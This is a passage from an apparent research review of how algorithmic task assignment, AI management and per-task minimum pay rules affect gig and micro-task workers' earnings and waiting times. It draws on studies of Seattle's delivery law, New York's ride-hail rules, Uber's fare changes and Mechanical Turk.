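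Suppose ten workers share 100 tasks that take six minutes each. Forty of the tasks pay $0.80 and sixty pay $0.30. If the workers divide both kinds evenly, each works for an hour and earns $5.00. If one worker learns to take only the better-paid tasks, that person earns $8.00 for the hour and the other nine average $4.67.

If all ten workers want the better tasks, there are only four for each of them. They would each earn $3.20 for 24 minutes' work and then have to wait or take the worse tasks. If they took the worse tasks, they would be back at $5.00 and would have lost any time they had spent competing for the better ones.

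So most of the gain would probably disappear unless requesters raised their rates. Low-paying requesters might do so if their tasks went undone, but nearly every worker would have to refuse those tasks, including newcomers who need approvals. A platform could instead set a minimum rate for everyone, and researchers have tested a minimum wage in a randomised experiment.

Savage and colleagues' search data show how much the rule depends on the supply of tasks. The median time to find a task that fitted the rule was 46 seconds in the first period and 131 seconds for the control group in the second. Too few people were following the rule to have caused this increase, but widespread use could also lengthen searches.

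Competition for tasks can also distort experiments on recommenders. In the example, the worker with the rule earns $3.33 an hour more than the others, although the ten workers' total income has not changed. Comparing them in an experiment would make a transfer between workers look like an overall gain. Sekiya and colleagues reduced this problem in their Timee trial by changing the recommender for a whole prefecture, so that treated and untreated workers were not competing in the same local market.

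### Replacing managers with an algorithm

The most direct test of algorithmic assignment comes from salaried office work. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in 2023. An algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts using each case's complexity, deadline and expected processing time. Managers assigned cases from the same pool to the other 39.

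Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished about 40% of them by the end of the year. The rate was about five percentage points lower under the algorithm (p = 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance). The researchers found no difference in fines or in how often companies appealed.

Managers seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked, such as who wrote well and who could work under pressure. Ferreira and Cermeño León found that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and they argue that the algorithm ended this practice. The experiment may exaggerate the managers' advantage, because they had fewer analysts to consider than usual.

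The software did better as an aid to analysts. Showing them a suggested completion date raised the share of cases they finished on time by about four percentage points, with the gain mostly in cases that managers had assigned.

Algorithmic assignment loses less personal knowledge of workers on a micro-task platform, since no manager there knows thousands of people. But some requesters return to the same few workers because they trust their work. If software chose the workers instead, these requesters could lose a reliable team and the workers a regular source of income.

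### When only the apparent source changes

An experiment in a warehouse owned by the Chinese retailer Alibaba kept the assignment rule the same and changed only who appeared to be applying it, whereas in Peru the algorithm changed which cases people received. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes the 15-day study of pickers, the workers who collect products from shelves. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, 50 pickers completed nearly 4,500 lists of about 20 items each.

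Half of the pickers got their lists from a person, and the other half got theirs from a machine by scanning a barcode. Those who used the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked 16% to 18% faster. The gain in speed was largest among workers who said they were sensitive to unfairness. A second experiment with different warehouse workers produced similar results.

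Some lists include heavier items or longer walks, so the pickers had a reason to care whether a manager or a machine handed them out. A machine has no friends to favour. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* describes workers' worries that managers do not share out the harder lists fairly.

It is less clear that the machine made pickers work faster than before. They normally took a printed list from a pile, so having a person hand them lists was also new. If they disliked that change, some of the difference could come from the comparison group slowing down. A third group using the old pile would have shown whether this happened.

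Faster picking did not necessarily benefit the workers, because Alibaba paid them by the hour and received more output for the same basic wage. On a piece-rate platform, the same increase in speed would raise hourly pay by 16% to 18%, if there were enough tasks.

### Telling job seekers that software chose them

In another experiment, mentioning an algorithm put people off. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at a US university about short-term jobs. Employers had chosen keywords and software had searched student profiles for those keywords, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the recommendations to either. They randomly told students that the recommendation came from the employer or from AI, or gave no source.

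Overall, 8.2% of students clicked on the job. Mentioning AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, or 28%, compared with giving no source. Mentioning the employer made almost no difference.

One possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid advice or decisions from software even when they are as good as a person's. The drop was 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Among STEM students it was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Bana and Boudreau suggest that technical students may be less averse because they understand the software better, although the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance.

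Students might also have reasonably expected more competition when the recommendation came from software, because an employer who recommends someone has probably contacted only a few people, whereas software can email thousands. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a later paper on what appears to be the same experiment, gives more weight to this kind of reasoning, linking the drop to what job seekers expected about competition, match quality and the information AI uses. The pattern was clearest among those with STEM backgrounds.

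### Why reactions differ

The pickers' alternative to an algorithm was a manager who might have favourites, so the machine seemed impartial. The students' alternative was an employer who might be personally interested in them, so the use of AI suggested a mass mailing. Pickers also had to complete whatever list they received, while students had to decide whether applying was worth the effort.

Micro-task workers may trust software to share tasks more evenly than a requester would, but still ignore its invitations because they assume that thousands of others received them too.

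Findings also depend on how a study is done. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, point out that people who imagine having an AI manager often dislike the idea, while studies of people who already have one tend to find more positive views. People are poor at predicting how they will feel, and news coverage may influence their predictions. Workers who already have an AI manager may have chosen that kind of job, or may fear that their employer will see their answers.

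Dong and colleagues randomly assigned 504 Mechanical Turk workers to either AI or human management. They found no significant difference between the two groups in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment.

An experiment that introduces and announces an algorithm at the same time measures only the combined effect of what the software does and how people feel about it. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* separated the two in a field experiment at a company that used AI to give employees feedback. It found strong evidence that the AI raised productivity by improving the feedback, but that telling employees the feedback came from AI lowered productivity.

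Small changes in wording can matter. For *The Effects of Autonomy and Task meaning in Algorithmic Management of Crowdwork*, Toyoda, Lucas and Gratch (2020) paid 560 Mechanical Turk workers to count cells in at least 25 microscope images. They told some workers that the work would help diagnose malaria and asked others only to count "target objects". Software gave everyone feedback, either as a "supervisor" that used words like "must" or as a "support agent" that made suggestions.

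The researchers measured engagement by how closely a worker's counts rose and fell with the true number of cells from image to image. A score of 1 would mean the worker's counts put the images in the correct order.

| Average engagement | Support agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Workers knew the purpose | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Workers did not know the purpose | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Firm wording worked better when people did not know why the task mattered, and gentle wording worked better when they did, though the latter difference was only marginally significant. People who knew the purpose also reported too many infected cells, perhaps because they were keen to find them.

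None of this showed up in workers' self-reported motivation, which was high in every group. The wording also persuaded few workers to continue. Workers in all four groups counted an average of about 30 images out of a possible 100. The 75 optional images would have taken about an hour and paid $3 at most, which probably explains why few people did them.

### Feeling fairly treated while earning less

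Perceived fairness can be a poor guide to pay. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, recruited 382 players of the video game Minecraft through Prolific. Each player had three ten-minute attempts at making an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, $0.20 or $0.50 respectively.

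Players earned an average of $0.29 a round with a human manager and $0.18, about 40% less, with an AI manager that followed set rules. However, they did not rate their treatment by the AI as detectably less fair or report less motivation. Players' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill when the manager was human, but less so when it was the rule-based AI.

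A different AI manager, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, paid only $0.11 a round. Players considered it less fair and lost motivation, perhaps because the pay cut was larger or because its ratings made less sense to them.

The players were mostly young men who worked for about half an hour, so they might not stay as tolerant in a job they relied on for income. The experiment also concerned ratings and pay, not task allocation. Still, workers who say an allocation system is fair could be earning less under it, so a platform's satisfaction survey cannot replace data on hourly pay.

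### What platforms have tested

Online platforms routinely run randomised tests, but those they publish mostly measure activity. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes tests that split a job site's members into two equal groups. New recommendation and search software raised the number of job applications by 1.5%. If the number of openings stayed the same, job seekers as a group did more unpaid work applying for them.

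Some experiments come closer to measuring what workers gain, including those of Bied and colleagues on ordinary job search. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* (Chan, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a large delivery riders' union in Asia, in which a more collaborative form of algorithmic control increased both riders' monetary rewards and the intrinsic rewards they got from the work itself. The experiment concerned how much say riders have alongside the software, and delivery differs from micro-tasks in many ways, but it shows that researchers can measure both kinds of reward.

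The Timee trial is the closest recent test of a task recommender, but it did not measure earnings or wellbeing. Workers given the new recommender were more likely to save a listing they were shown, apparently because they saw the same listings less often.

No micro-task platform appears to have published a randomised test of how a task recommender affects workers' earnings or wellbeing. Prolific could run one using the email invitations it sends to randomly chosen eligible people. It could compare recipients' later earnings and hours spent looking for studies with those of eligible people who were not emailed.

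## Minimum pay per task: what happened to waiting time and earnings

When one worker learns to pick better-paid tasks, much of the gain comes at other workers' expense. A minimum rate avoids this by raising the pay for every low-paid task at once. Some US cities have set minimum rates for delivery and ride-hailing trips, and trip records show what happened to drivers' waiting time and earnings afterwards.

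### Why a higher rate may not raise hourly pay

Hourly earnings equal the pay per task multiplied by the number of tasks a worker finds in an hour. Suppose people can earn $15 an hour elsewhere and a delivery pays $7.50. If drivers find more than two deliveries an hour, the app pays better than other work and more people join. They stop joining once each driver finds two an hour and earns $15.

Suppose a new law raises the pay to $10 per delivery. At two deliveries an hour, drivers earn $20 an hour, so more people sign up and existing drivers work longer. This continues until each driver finds only 1.5 deliveries an hour, which brings earnings back to $15 an hour. Economists call this free entry, because new workers can join whenever earnings look attractive.

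In ordinary jobs, a minimum wage may lead employers to cut some positions, but the people who keep theirs get the higher wage. A delivery app instead spreads its work across everyone who logs in, so when work is short they all wait longer, unless a priority score shifts most of the waiting onto low-ranked drivers.

In the model that An, Garin and Kovak (2025) set out in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, a minimum rate per task raises earnings only if something limits entry and customers do not cut back much when prices rise. To see why both matter, suppose drivers work 100 hours in total and complete 200 deliveries at $7.50, earning $15 an hour. The rate then rises to $10:

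| Customers' response | Deliveries | Total pay | Hourly pay if drivers still work 100 hours | Hours worked once free entry returns pay to $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 10% less | 180 | $1,800 | $18 | 120 |
| Order 30% less | 140 | $1,400 | $14 | 93 |

Limiting entry preserves the pay gain when orders fall by 10%, but not when they fall by 30%, because a drop that large reduces drivers' total pay.

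### Seattle's delivery law

Since 13 January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay at least $0.44 a minute plus $0.74 a mile, or $5 per offer if that is more. The minimum covers time and distance from when a driver accepts a job until it is finished, but not time spent waiting for an offer. Tips do not count towards the minimum.

An and colleagues used records from Gridwise, an app for tracking earnings across platforms. The app covers roughly 10% of platform drivers in Washington State. They compared drivers who had worked mainly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in the state, from August 2023 to July 2024. The main results cover 1,285 highly active drivers, who had been making more than about 20 deliveries a month.

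| Highly active Seattle drivers | Average before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month | 106 | −16 |
| Hours on the apps per month | 54 | −1 (not significant) |
| Deliveries per hour | 1.98 | −0.34 |
| Minutes between deliveries (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 6.9 | +5.4 |
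| Utilisation (Uber Eats and Grubhub) | 76% | −11 points |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | +$28 (not significant) |

Average base pay per delivery in Seattle more than doubled, from $5.37 to $12.52. The overall increase for these drivers was smaller because they made about half of their deliveries outside the city, where the law did not apply.

Drivers' monthly earnings rose in the first month, when pay per delivery had gone up but the number of deliveries had not yet fallen. From the second month, drivers who kept working completed 20% to 30% fewer deliveries, and the gain in earnings disappeared. They also drove about a quarter of a mile further between deliveries, so they spent at least some of the extra waiting time driving.

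Lower tips cost these drivers $144 a month, nearly as much as the $155 they gained in base pay. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats had added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart had stopped letting customers tip at checkout. An and colleagues could not tell whether the companies removed the option to protect profits or to turn drivers against the law. If removing it was a political tactic, tips might recover once the companies accept the law as permanent. Micro-task workers rarely depend on tips, so lost tips would probably not offset their gains from a pay floor.

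### How firm is the finding of no gain?

The estimated effect on monthly earnings is imprecise. The 95% range calculated from its standard error runs from a loss of about $83 to a gain of $139, or roughly −8% to +13%.

Hourly pay may have risen a little, before subtracting drivers' extra costs. Multiplying average pay per delivery by average deliveries per hour gives about $20.50 an hour before the law and $22.90 with the estimated effects added, an increase of 11%. The calculation is rough, because a product of averages can differ from the true average and the researchers had to estimate some of the hours.

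The evidence for free entry is also only suggestive. Total deliveries in Seattle fell, but deliveries by newcomers followed almost the same path as in the rest of the state. Within three months, newcomers were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the data, while elsewhere in the state established drivers still made twice as many as newcomers. So newcomers kept arriving at the usual rate even though there was less work to share, but the law did not set off a visible rush of new drivers.

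Established Seattle drivers also moved some of their work to nearby areas outside the city, which explains part of the fall in their share. An and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough drop in orders could have eliminated the earnings gain even if new drivers had not been able to join freely.

For less active drivers, who had averaged six deliveries a month, the law raised pay per delivery by $3.24 with no detectable fall in the number of deliveries they made. Their monthly earnings rose by $23 from a base of $63, but this was not statistically significant either. Many of them had stopped delivering by then, so the estimate is based on few people. If the gain is real, the law may have helped occasional drivers while doing little for those who relied on the work most.

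### Uber's fare changes

Fare changes at Uber show more clearly how quickly a market adjusts, because they happened many times in many cities and before Uber introduced tipping. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) covers 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017. Most of the changes were cuts, but increases had similar effects in the opposite direction.

In the first week after a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6%. After eight weeks, they were not clearly different from before the increase. Averaged over the whole period, a 10% higher fare was associated with 0.7% higher hourly earnings, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

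The offsetting changes nearly cancel out the higher fare. Surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times, fell by about 2% on average, and utilisation fell by 7%. Multiplying the three effects gives

1.10 × 0.98 × 0.93 ≈ 1.003,

so hourly pay hardly changes. Passengers bought about 2.5% fewer hours of transport, while drivers spent roughly 5% more hours on the app.

Hall and colleagues think drivers were probably still slightly better off, since they chose to work more. Drivers also travel about 30% more slowly without a passenger, which saves fuel. Passengers waited about 6% less time for a car, because more idle drivers were nearby. Requesters on a micro-task platform could benefit similarly if workers waiting for tasks completed new batches sooner.

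Hall and Knoepfle worked for Uber and owned shares in it, and Horton's spouse had previously worked there and owned shares. The results are also close to what Uber would want regulators to believe. However, the research contract did not give Uber the right to review the paper before publication, and the results fit the pattern that An and colleagues found in Seattle using data from a different company.

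### A minimum hourly wage in an online labour market

Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, tested how employers respond when they have to pay more. The experiment ran on a site where firms post jobs such as data entry or programming and workers bid an hourly rate. Marginal Revolution's *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021), a blog post about the experiment, describes 160,000 job postings with randomly assigned minimums of $0, $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Workers could not bid below a job's minimum.

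Employers subject to a minimum hourly wage hired somewhat less often and paid higher hourly wages, but bought far fewer hours of work. Part of the fall in hours came from employers switching to more productive workers. For example, a firm might have paid someone $2 an hour for a 15-hour job. Under a $3 minimum, it could instead hire someone who finishes in ten hours, for the same $30, and the slower worker would lose the job.

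After the experiment, the site introduced minimum pay across the whole market. Employers continued to prefer more productive workers, and they posted far fewer of the jobs that the minimum would have affected.

The experiment provides little evidence about free entry, because jobs with and without a minimum drew on the same pool of workers, but it does show that a pay floor can change who gets the work. Micro-task requesters who had to pay more might raise their approval-rate filters, which would shut out more newcomers.

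### New York's rule counts waiting time

New York City has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since 2019. An earlier study had found that 85% of drivers earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025). Unlike Seattle's delivery law, New York's formula takes waiting into account:

minimum pay for a trip = (time and distance rates for the trip) / utilisation.

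Here utilisation is the time all drivers spend with passengers divided by the time they are logged in. The commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives the example of drivers who log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million. Utilisation is 50%, so a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay $40.

This gives companies a reason to limit the number of new drivers, because every extra idle driver lowers utilisation and raises the required pay. The commission expected companies to stop taking on new drivers, but they kept adding more and later met the utilisation target by temporarily shutting existing drivers out of the apps.

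If the companies in the commission's example block log-ins for 400,000 of the million hours drivers spend without passengers, measured utilisation rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the required pay for the $20 trip falls from $40 to $32. A driver who waits in the car to get back on the app has as much unpaid time as before, but the formula no longer counts the time spent locked out.

Uber began these lockouts in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. The commission's chair, David Do, testified that the lockouts' main purpose was "to artificially inflate the utilization rate" (citymeetings.nyc, *driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, 2025).

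The companies disputed this account. They first attributed the lockouts to low demand, and PYMNTS reports in *Uber Responds to NYC Minimum Pay Rule With Driver Lockouts* that they also blamed each other and the commission. The New York City Comptroller (2024), who was campaigning against the lockouts with a drivers' union, cited a Bloomberg investigation that linked the lockouts to lower income, longer hours and worse mental health among drivers.

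In June 2025, the commission reset the time-based utilisation rate from 58% to 53.3%, using data from the most recent 12 months without lockouts. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) puts the resulting pay rise at 5%. The companies must now give 72 hours' notice of a lockout, and cannot lock a driver out for at least 16 hours after the driver starts accepting trips. Each violation carries a $500 fine, according to WageIndicator's *What NYC’s 5% Ride-Hailing Pay Increase Really Means*. Before the vote, Lyft warned that lockouts could return as long as utilisation helped to determine pay, according to Transport Topics' *Uber, Lyft Drivers May See Higher Wages Under NYC Plan*.

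New York comes closer than Seattle to meeting both conditions for a pay floor to work. The city limits new for-hire vehicle licences, which restricts entry. Customers also seem fairly willing to pay more. An and colleagues cite research which found that a 10% higher price reduced trips by about 6.8%. Total fares would then rise by about 2.5%, so drivers as a group would gain much less than the 10% price increase, even without new entrants.

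### The case for monopsony

Free entry implies that workers will leave if pay falls below what they could earn elsewhere. But an employer with monopsony power can cut pay without losing many workers. In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) trace this power to the difficulty of finding other work, differences in which jobs people like, and a small number of employers.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that when a requester on Mechanical Turk raised pay by 10%, the supply of workers for its tasks rose by only about 1%. Workers did not move quickly to better-paid tasks, even though the platform had thousands of requesters and was free to search.

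Part of the evidence comes from about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. The researchers tracked how long each batch stayed on the site and used machine learning to account for differences in the tasks' descriptions, size and requirements. Among comparable batches, those with a 10% higher reward disappeared less than 1% sooner.

Experiments gave similar results. The working-paper version, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), describes a study of 1,800 workers who had agreed to hear about future tasks. The experimenters randomly split them into three equal groups and showed each group the same task at a different price. At three cents, 357 of 600 workers accepted it, and at five cents, 371 did. In another experiment, which asked people to think of uses for a brick, 52% of workers accepted the task for no extra pay and 69% for 25 cents.

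Requesters have little reason to pay more when a higher reward attracts few extra workers. Suppose a requester can get 100 workers at $0.50 each, and raising the reward to $0.55 for everyone brings in one more. The total cost rises from $50.00 to $55.55, so the extra answer costs $5.55. A requester who values each answer at $5 is therefore better off keeping the reward at $0.50.

More generally, if *ε* is the percentage rise in workers when pay rises by 1%, a requester that sets pay to maximise its own gain will pay a share

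*ε* / (1 + *ε*)

of what an extra worker's output is worth. With *ε* at 0.1, the share is 9%. Dube and colleagues also allow for workers' decisions to continue once they have started, and put the share at under 20%.

That figure assumes requesters use their full power, and nobody measured what the answers were worth to them. Workers' low response to pay is much better established, since the experiments and the posting data agree. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers differed in which tasks they liked and had trouble telling which ones paid well, because Mechanical Turk did not let them sort tasks by hourly pay.

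### Monopsony and free entry together

Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, estimates that Uber uses its power over drivers to hold their earnings down by 15%, mainly through its commission. But Fisher concludes that a minimum rate for time with passengers would probably harm drivers. In the model, Uber responds by raising fares instead of reducing its commission. Passengers then book fewer trips, and drivers lose more from the extra waiting than they gain from the higher rate.

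Fisher tested the model on Seattle's 2021 minimum rate for ride-hailing trips, a separate rule from the delivery law. The model predicted an 11% fall in hourly earnings, close to the 10% that Uber reported. The match is weaker support for the model than it appears, because the rule affected Uber and the model already relies on Hall and colleagues' estimate of how fares affect utilisation.

Fisher's alternative, a cap on the commission, would raise hourly earnings by an estimated 14%. A cap directly raises drivers' share of each fare, although the model still predicts higher fares and longer waits. On a micro-task platform, a similar cap would limit the platform's or recruiter's cut but would not stop requesters from setting low prices.

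### What a floor might do for micro-tasks

The $0.50 task from the earlier example, with four minutes of work and two of searching, brings in $5.00 an hour before rejections. If a platform raises the minimum reward to $0.75, the two views lead to different predictions:

| | Free entry | Monopsony, with a fixed number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Falls if requesters cut back | Changes little while tasks are still worth more than $0.75 to requesters |
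| Search time per task | Rises from two minutes to five | Stays near two minutes |
| Hourly earnings | Return to $5.00 | Rise to $7.50 |
| Utilisation | Falls from 67% to 44% | Stays at 67% |

A platform that published only pay per task would show a 50% raise in both cases. To find out whether workers had gained, it would also need to record how long they searched for tasks.

Monopsony makes requesters more likely to keep posting tasks at a higher price, because many tasks may be worth far more to them than they pay. But new workers can still join, so even if requesters posted every task as before, workers could end up searching longer for tasks until hourly earnings fell back to their old level.

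Higher pay attracted few extra workers in the Mechanical Turk experiments, but this does not rule out rapid entry. The experiments offered single tasks to people who were already on the platform, so they could not measure how many people would sign up after hearing that pay had improved everywhere. Uber's markets took about eight weeks to adjust.

A pay floor is therefore more likely to raise earnings on platforms that limit how many people can work. An AI-training company that needs lawyers or speakers of a rare language cannot quickly find thousands more of them. Joining an open site for simple tasks is easier than becoming a driver, because it requires no car, so workers there would probably lose much of the gain to longer searches for tasks. Requesters may also be more sensitive to price than they were on Mechanical Turk before 2018, because AI models can now do much of the labelling.

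Prolific's minimum hourly rate, like Seattle's delivery law, does not cover waiting time. Nor do voluntary fair-pay tools if they count only working time. A rule like New York's would cover it, but waiting is harder to measure online. Fisher notes that drivers can stay logged in at home with no intention of accepting a trip, and a micro-task worker can leave a dashboard open all day while doing something else. A platform that had to pay for that time would have a strong reason to restrict who could log in.

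## Data requests, court cases and inspections: what they revealed about dispatch and pay

Two of the researchers who studied Uber's fare changes worked for the company and could use its records, but outsiders usually have to force companies to hand records over. European data protection law lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them, and it restricts important decisions that software makes without human involvement. Drivers, unions and regulators have used these rules to learn how ride-hailing and delivery apps assign work and set pay. Crowdsourcing platforms have faced much less of this scrutiny.

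### The dispute over individually set pay

Uber used to calculate drivers' pay from published rates for time and distance. It has since moved many drivers to "upfront" fares, which software sets for each trip and drivers see before they accept. Uber says these fares can depend on the time to reach the passenger, the time to the destination and demand there, among other factors. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reports that a company spokesperson did not respond when asked how the algorithm calculates fares.

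In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal argues that algorithmic pay systems discriminate between workers. The idea comes from price discrimination, where a shop charges each customer as much as it thinks that customer will pay. An app that records which offers a driver accepts could do the reverse and pay each driver as little as that driver will take. Dubal argues that this violates the spirit of equal pay laws and leaves workers guessing how firms set their wages. She proposes a ban on the practice, which workers could not waive.

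Dubal's definition includes any system that uses detailed data and changing formulas to pay people different hourly wages for broadly similar work. The data may cover a driver's past behaviour or only location or demand. The definition also covers decisions about who gets which job.

In February 2024 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company could get better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behaviour. Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reports that Uber said he meant driver preferences, and that it was "categorically false" to suggest the company set individual prices from personal data.

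Even if Uber's denial is true, drivers could still earn different amounts because the software offers them different trips. Suppose some half-hour trips pay $12 and others pay $9. If the software keeps offering the $12 trips to one driver and the $9 trips to another, the first earns $24 an hour and the second $18. Dubal would call this wage discrimination, even though each trip pays the same whoever drives.

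### What British drivers' own records showed

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used data requests to study Uber drivers' pay in the UK. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. Through it, 258 drivers volunteered records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files, and nothing in them linked a passenger's fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by time.

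The study compares the years before and after Uber introduced what it calls dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Under this system, the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately, and Uber's share changes from trip to trip.

The researchers counted working hours in two ways. The first, which Uber uses, includes only the time drivers spend travelling to a passenger or carrying one. The second, which a UK employment tribunal used, also includes the time they spend logged in and available for work, and is close to the hours used to calculate effective hourly pay. Neither pay figure subtracts fuel, insurance or other costs.

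| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time travelling to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of utilisation, which fell from 60% to 53%. About four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from drivers waiting longer, and the rest from lower pay while they were busy. In most months from 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

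The new pricing system may not have caused the longer waits. Drivers at the researchers' workshop blamed a recruitment drive that had brought in thousands of competitors, which would fit the free-entry pattern that followed Uber's earlier fare changes. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in the number of drivers, passenger demand or traffic.

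The evidence on Uber's share is more direct. Uber had advertised a 25% commission. After the change, its share still averaged 25%, but the median was 29%, and on some trips it kept more than half the fare. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

Uber took a larger share of expensive trips, so the amount it kept could rise a lot even if its average share per trip stayed the same. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average share per trip is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40 total, or 32.5%.

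Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept, before its other costs, for each hour drivers were on trips rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Inflation may explain some of this increase, since UK prices rose sharply between the two periods and the researchers mention no adjustment for it here. The earlier period also includes the pandemic.

### Unequal and unpredictable pay

For 114 drivers, the records covered every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. This drop of £1.45 is less than half the £3.14 drop across all drivers, although the paper calls it larger. The two comparisons may treat inflation differently.

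Drivers whose pay fell after the change had earned about as much beforehand as drivers whose pay rose. The later gap between the two groups is weak evidence of growing inequality, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay had risen or fallen, and the groups would have separated even if pay had risen and fallen at random. The finding that 93 of the 114 drivers lost pay is more informative.

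To test whether pay had become harder to predict, the researchers trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. The model used more than 60 features, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, while one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

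Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' knowledge of what a trip should pay had become much less useful, but their results are less clear. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If the old patterns had disappeared, these models should have failed too. Uber also changed the format of its data in 2022, which may explain part of the collapse in other models' scores.

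Pay seems to have become predictable again within a year, since a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on 2024 data. Drivers could in principle have relearned the patterns, although they had far less data than the researchers.

The 258 volunteers were among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to volunteer. The volunteers were similar to other Uber drivers in age and sex, but their pay may still have differed.

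### Uber's staggered change in the United States

Unlike the British study, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) had a comparison group of drivers still on the old system. According to drivers' accounts, upfront fares reached markets in six US states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, while 15 states in the data kept published rates. Kala used 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers who had shared their records with the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group, and compared changes in pay where Uber switched with changes over the same period where it did not.

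The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates of the effect on base pay per trip range from a fall of $0.69 to a fall of $2.41. In the main comparison, the estimated fall is $1.27 for a driver who never rejects an offer and about $1 for a driver who rejects 26%, the sample average. These estimates are only marginally significant. A simpler version that assumes the same effect for every driver gives a fall of $0.76, which could be due to chance.

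Kala also found that drivers waited about 1.6 minutes less between trips. The average trip in the data paid $16.22, lasted 16.2 minutes and followed a gap of 17.4 minutes, which works out at $28.94 an hour. Combining the shorter wait with the different estimates for pay gives very different results for hourly earnings:

| Change in base pay per trip | Implied hourly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.69 | $29.10 | +1% |
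| −$1.00 | $28.52 | −1% |
| −$2.41 | $25.88 | −11% |

These rough calculations use averages and leave out waits longer than an hour. They suggest that shorter waits could have made up for most or all of a $1 cut per trip, so the draft does not establish that upfront fares lowered hourly pay.

### Does either study show pay tailored to a person?

In both countries, pay fell on at least one measure after the change and varied more between drivers. Many of the studies' other findings differed. Waiting times rose in the UK but fell in the United States. Passengers paid more in the UK, while Kala found that US fares fell by $2.88 a trip, more than any of the estimated cuts in drivers' pay. If those US estimates are right, Uber kept less per trip after the change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it used the new system mainly to take money from drivers.

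Kala's argument that Uber personalises pay relies on data about how often drivers reject offers. After the change, a driver whose rejection rate was ten percentage points lower lost another 11 cents per trip. Kala interprets this as the algorithm learning who would accept less. In the paper's theoretical model, Uber makes a low offer, sees who takes it, and keeps paying those drivers the low rate. Drivers who understood this would turn down some acceptable offers early on to seem unwilling to work for low pay.

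But the same pattern could appear if every driver received identical offers. Suppose two trips of the same length pay $8 and $12 under upfront fares. A driver who accepts both earns an average of $10 per trip, while one who rejects anything under $10 earns $12 per trip. Published rates would have paid the same for both trips, so being selective would not have raised a driver's average in this way. Upfront fares also made it easier to be selective, because drivers could see the price before accepting.

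The data contain only the trips drivers completed, so Kala cannot compare the offers that selective and unselective drivers received. The drivers' rejection rates come from their latest three months of driving, and the pay change itself may have altered them. When Kala estimated what the rates would have been without the change, their link with pay was no longer statistically significant.

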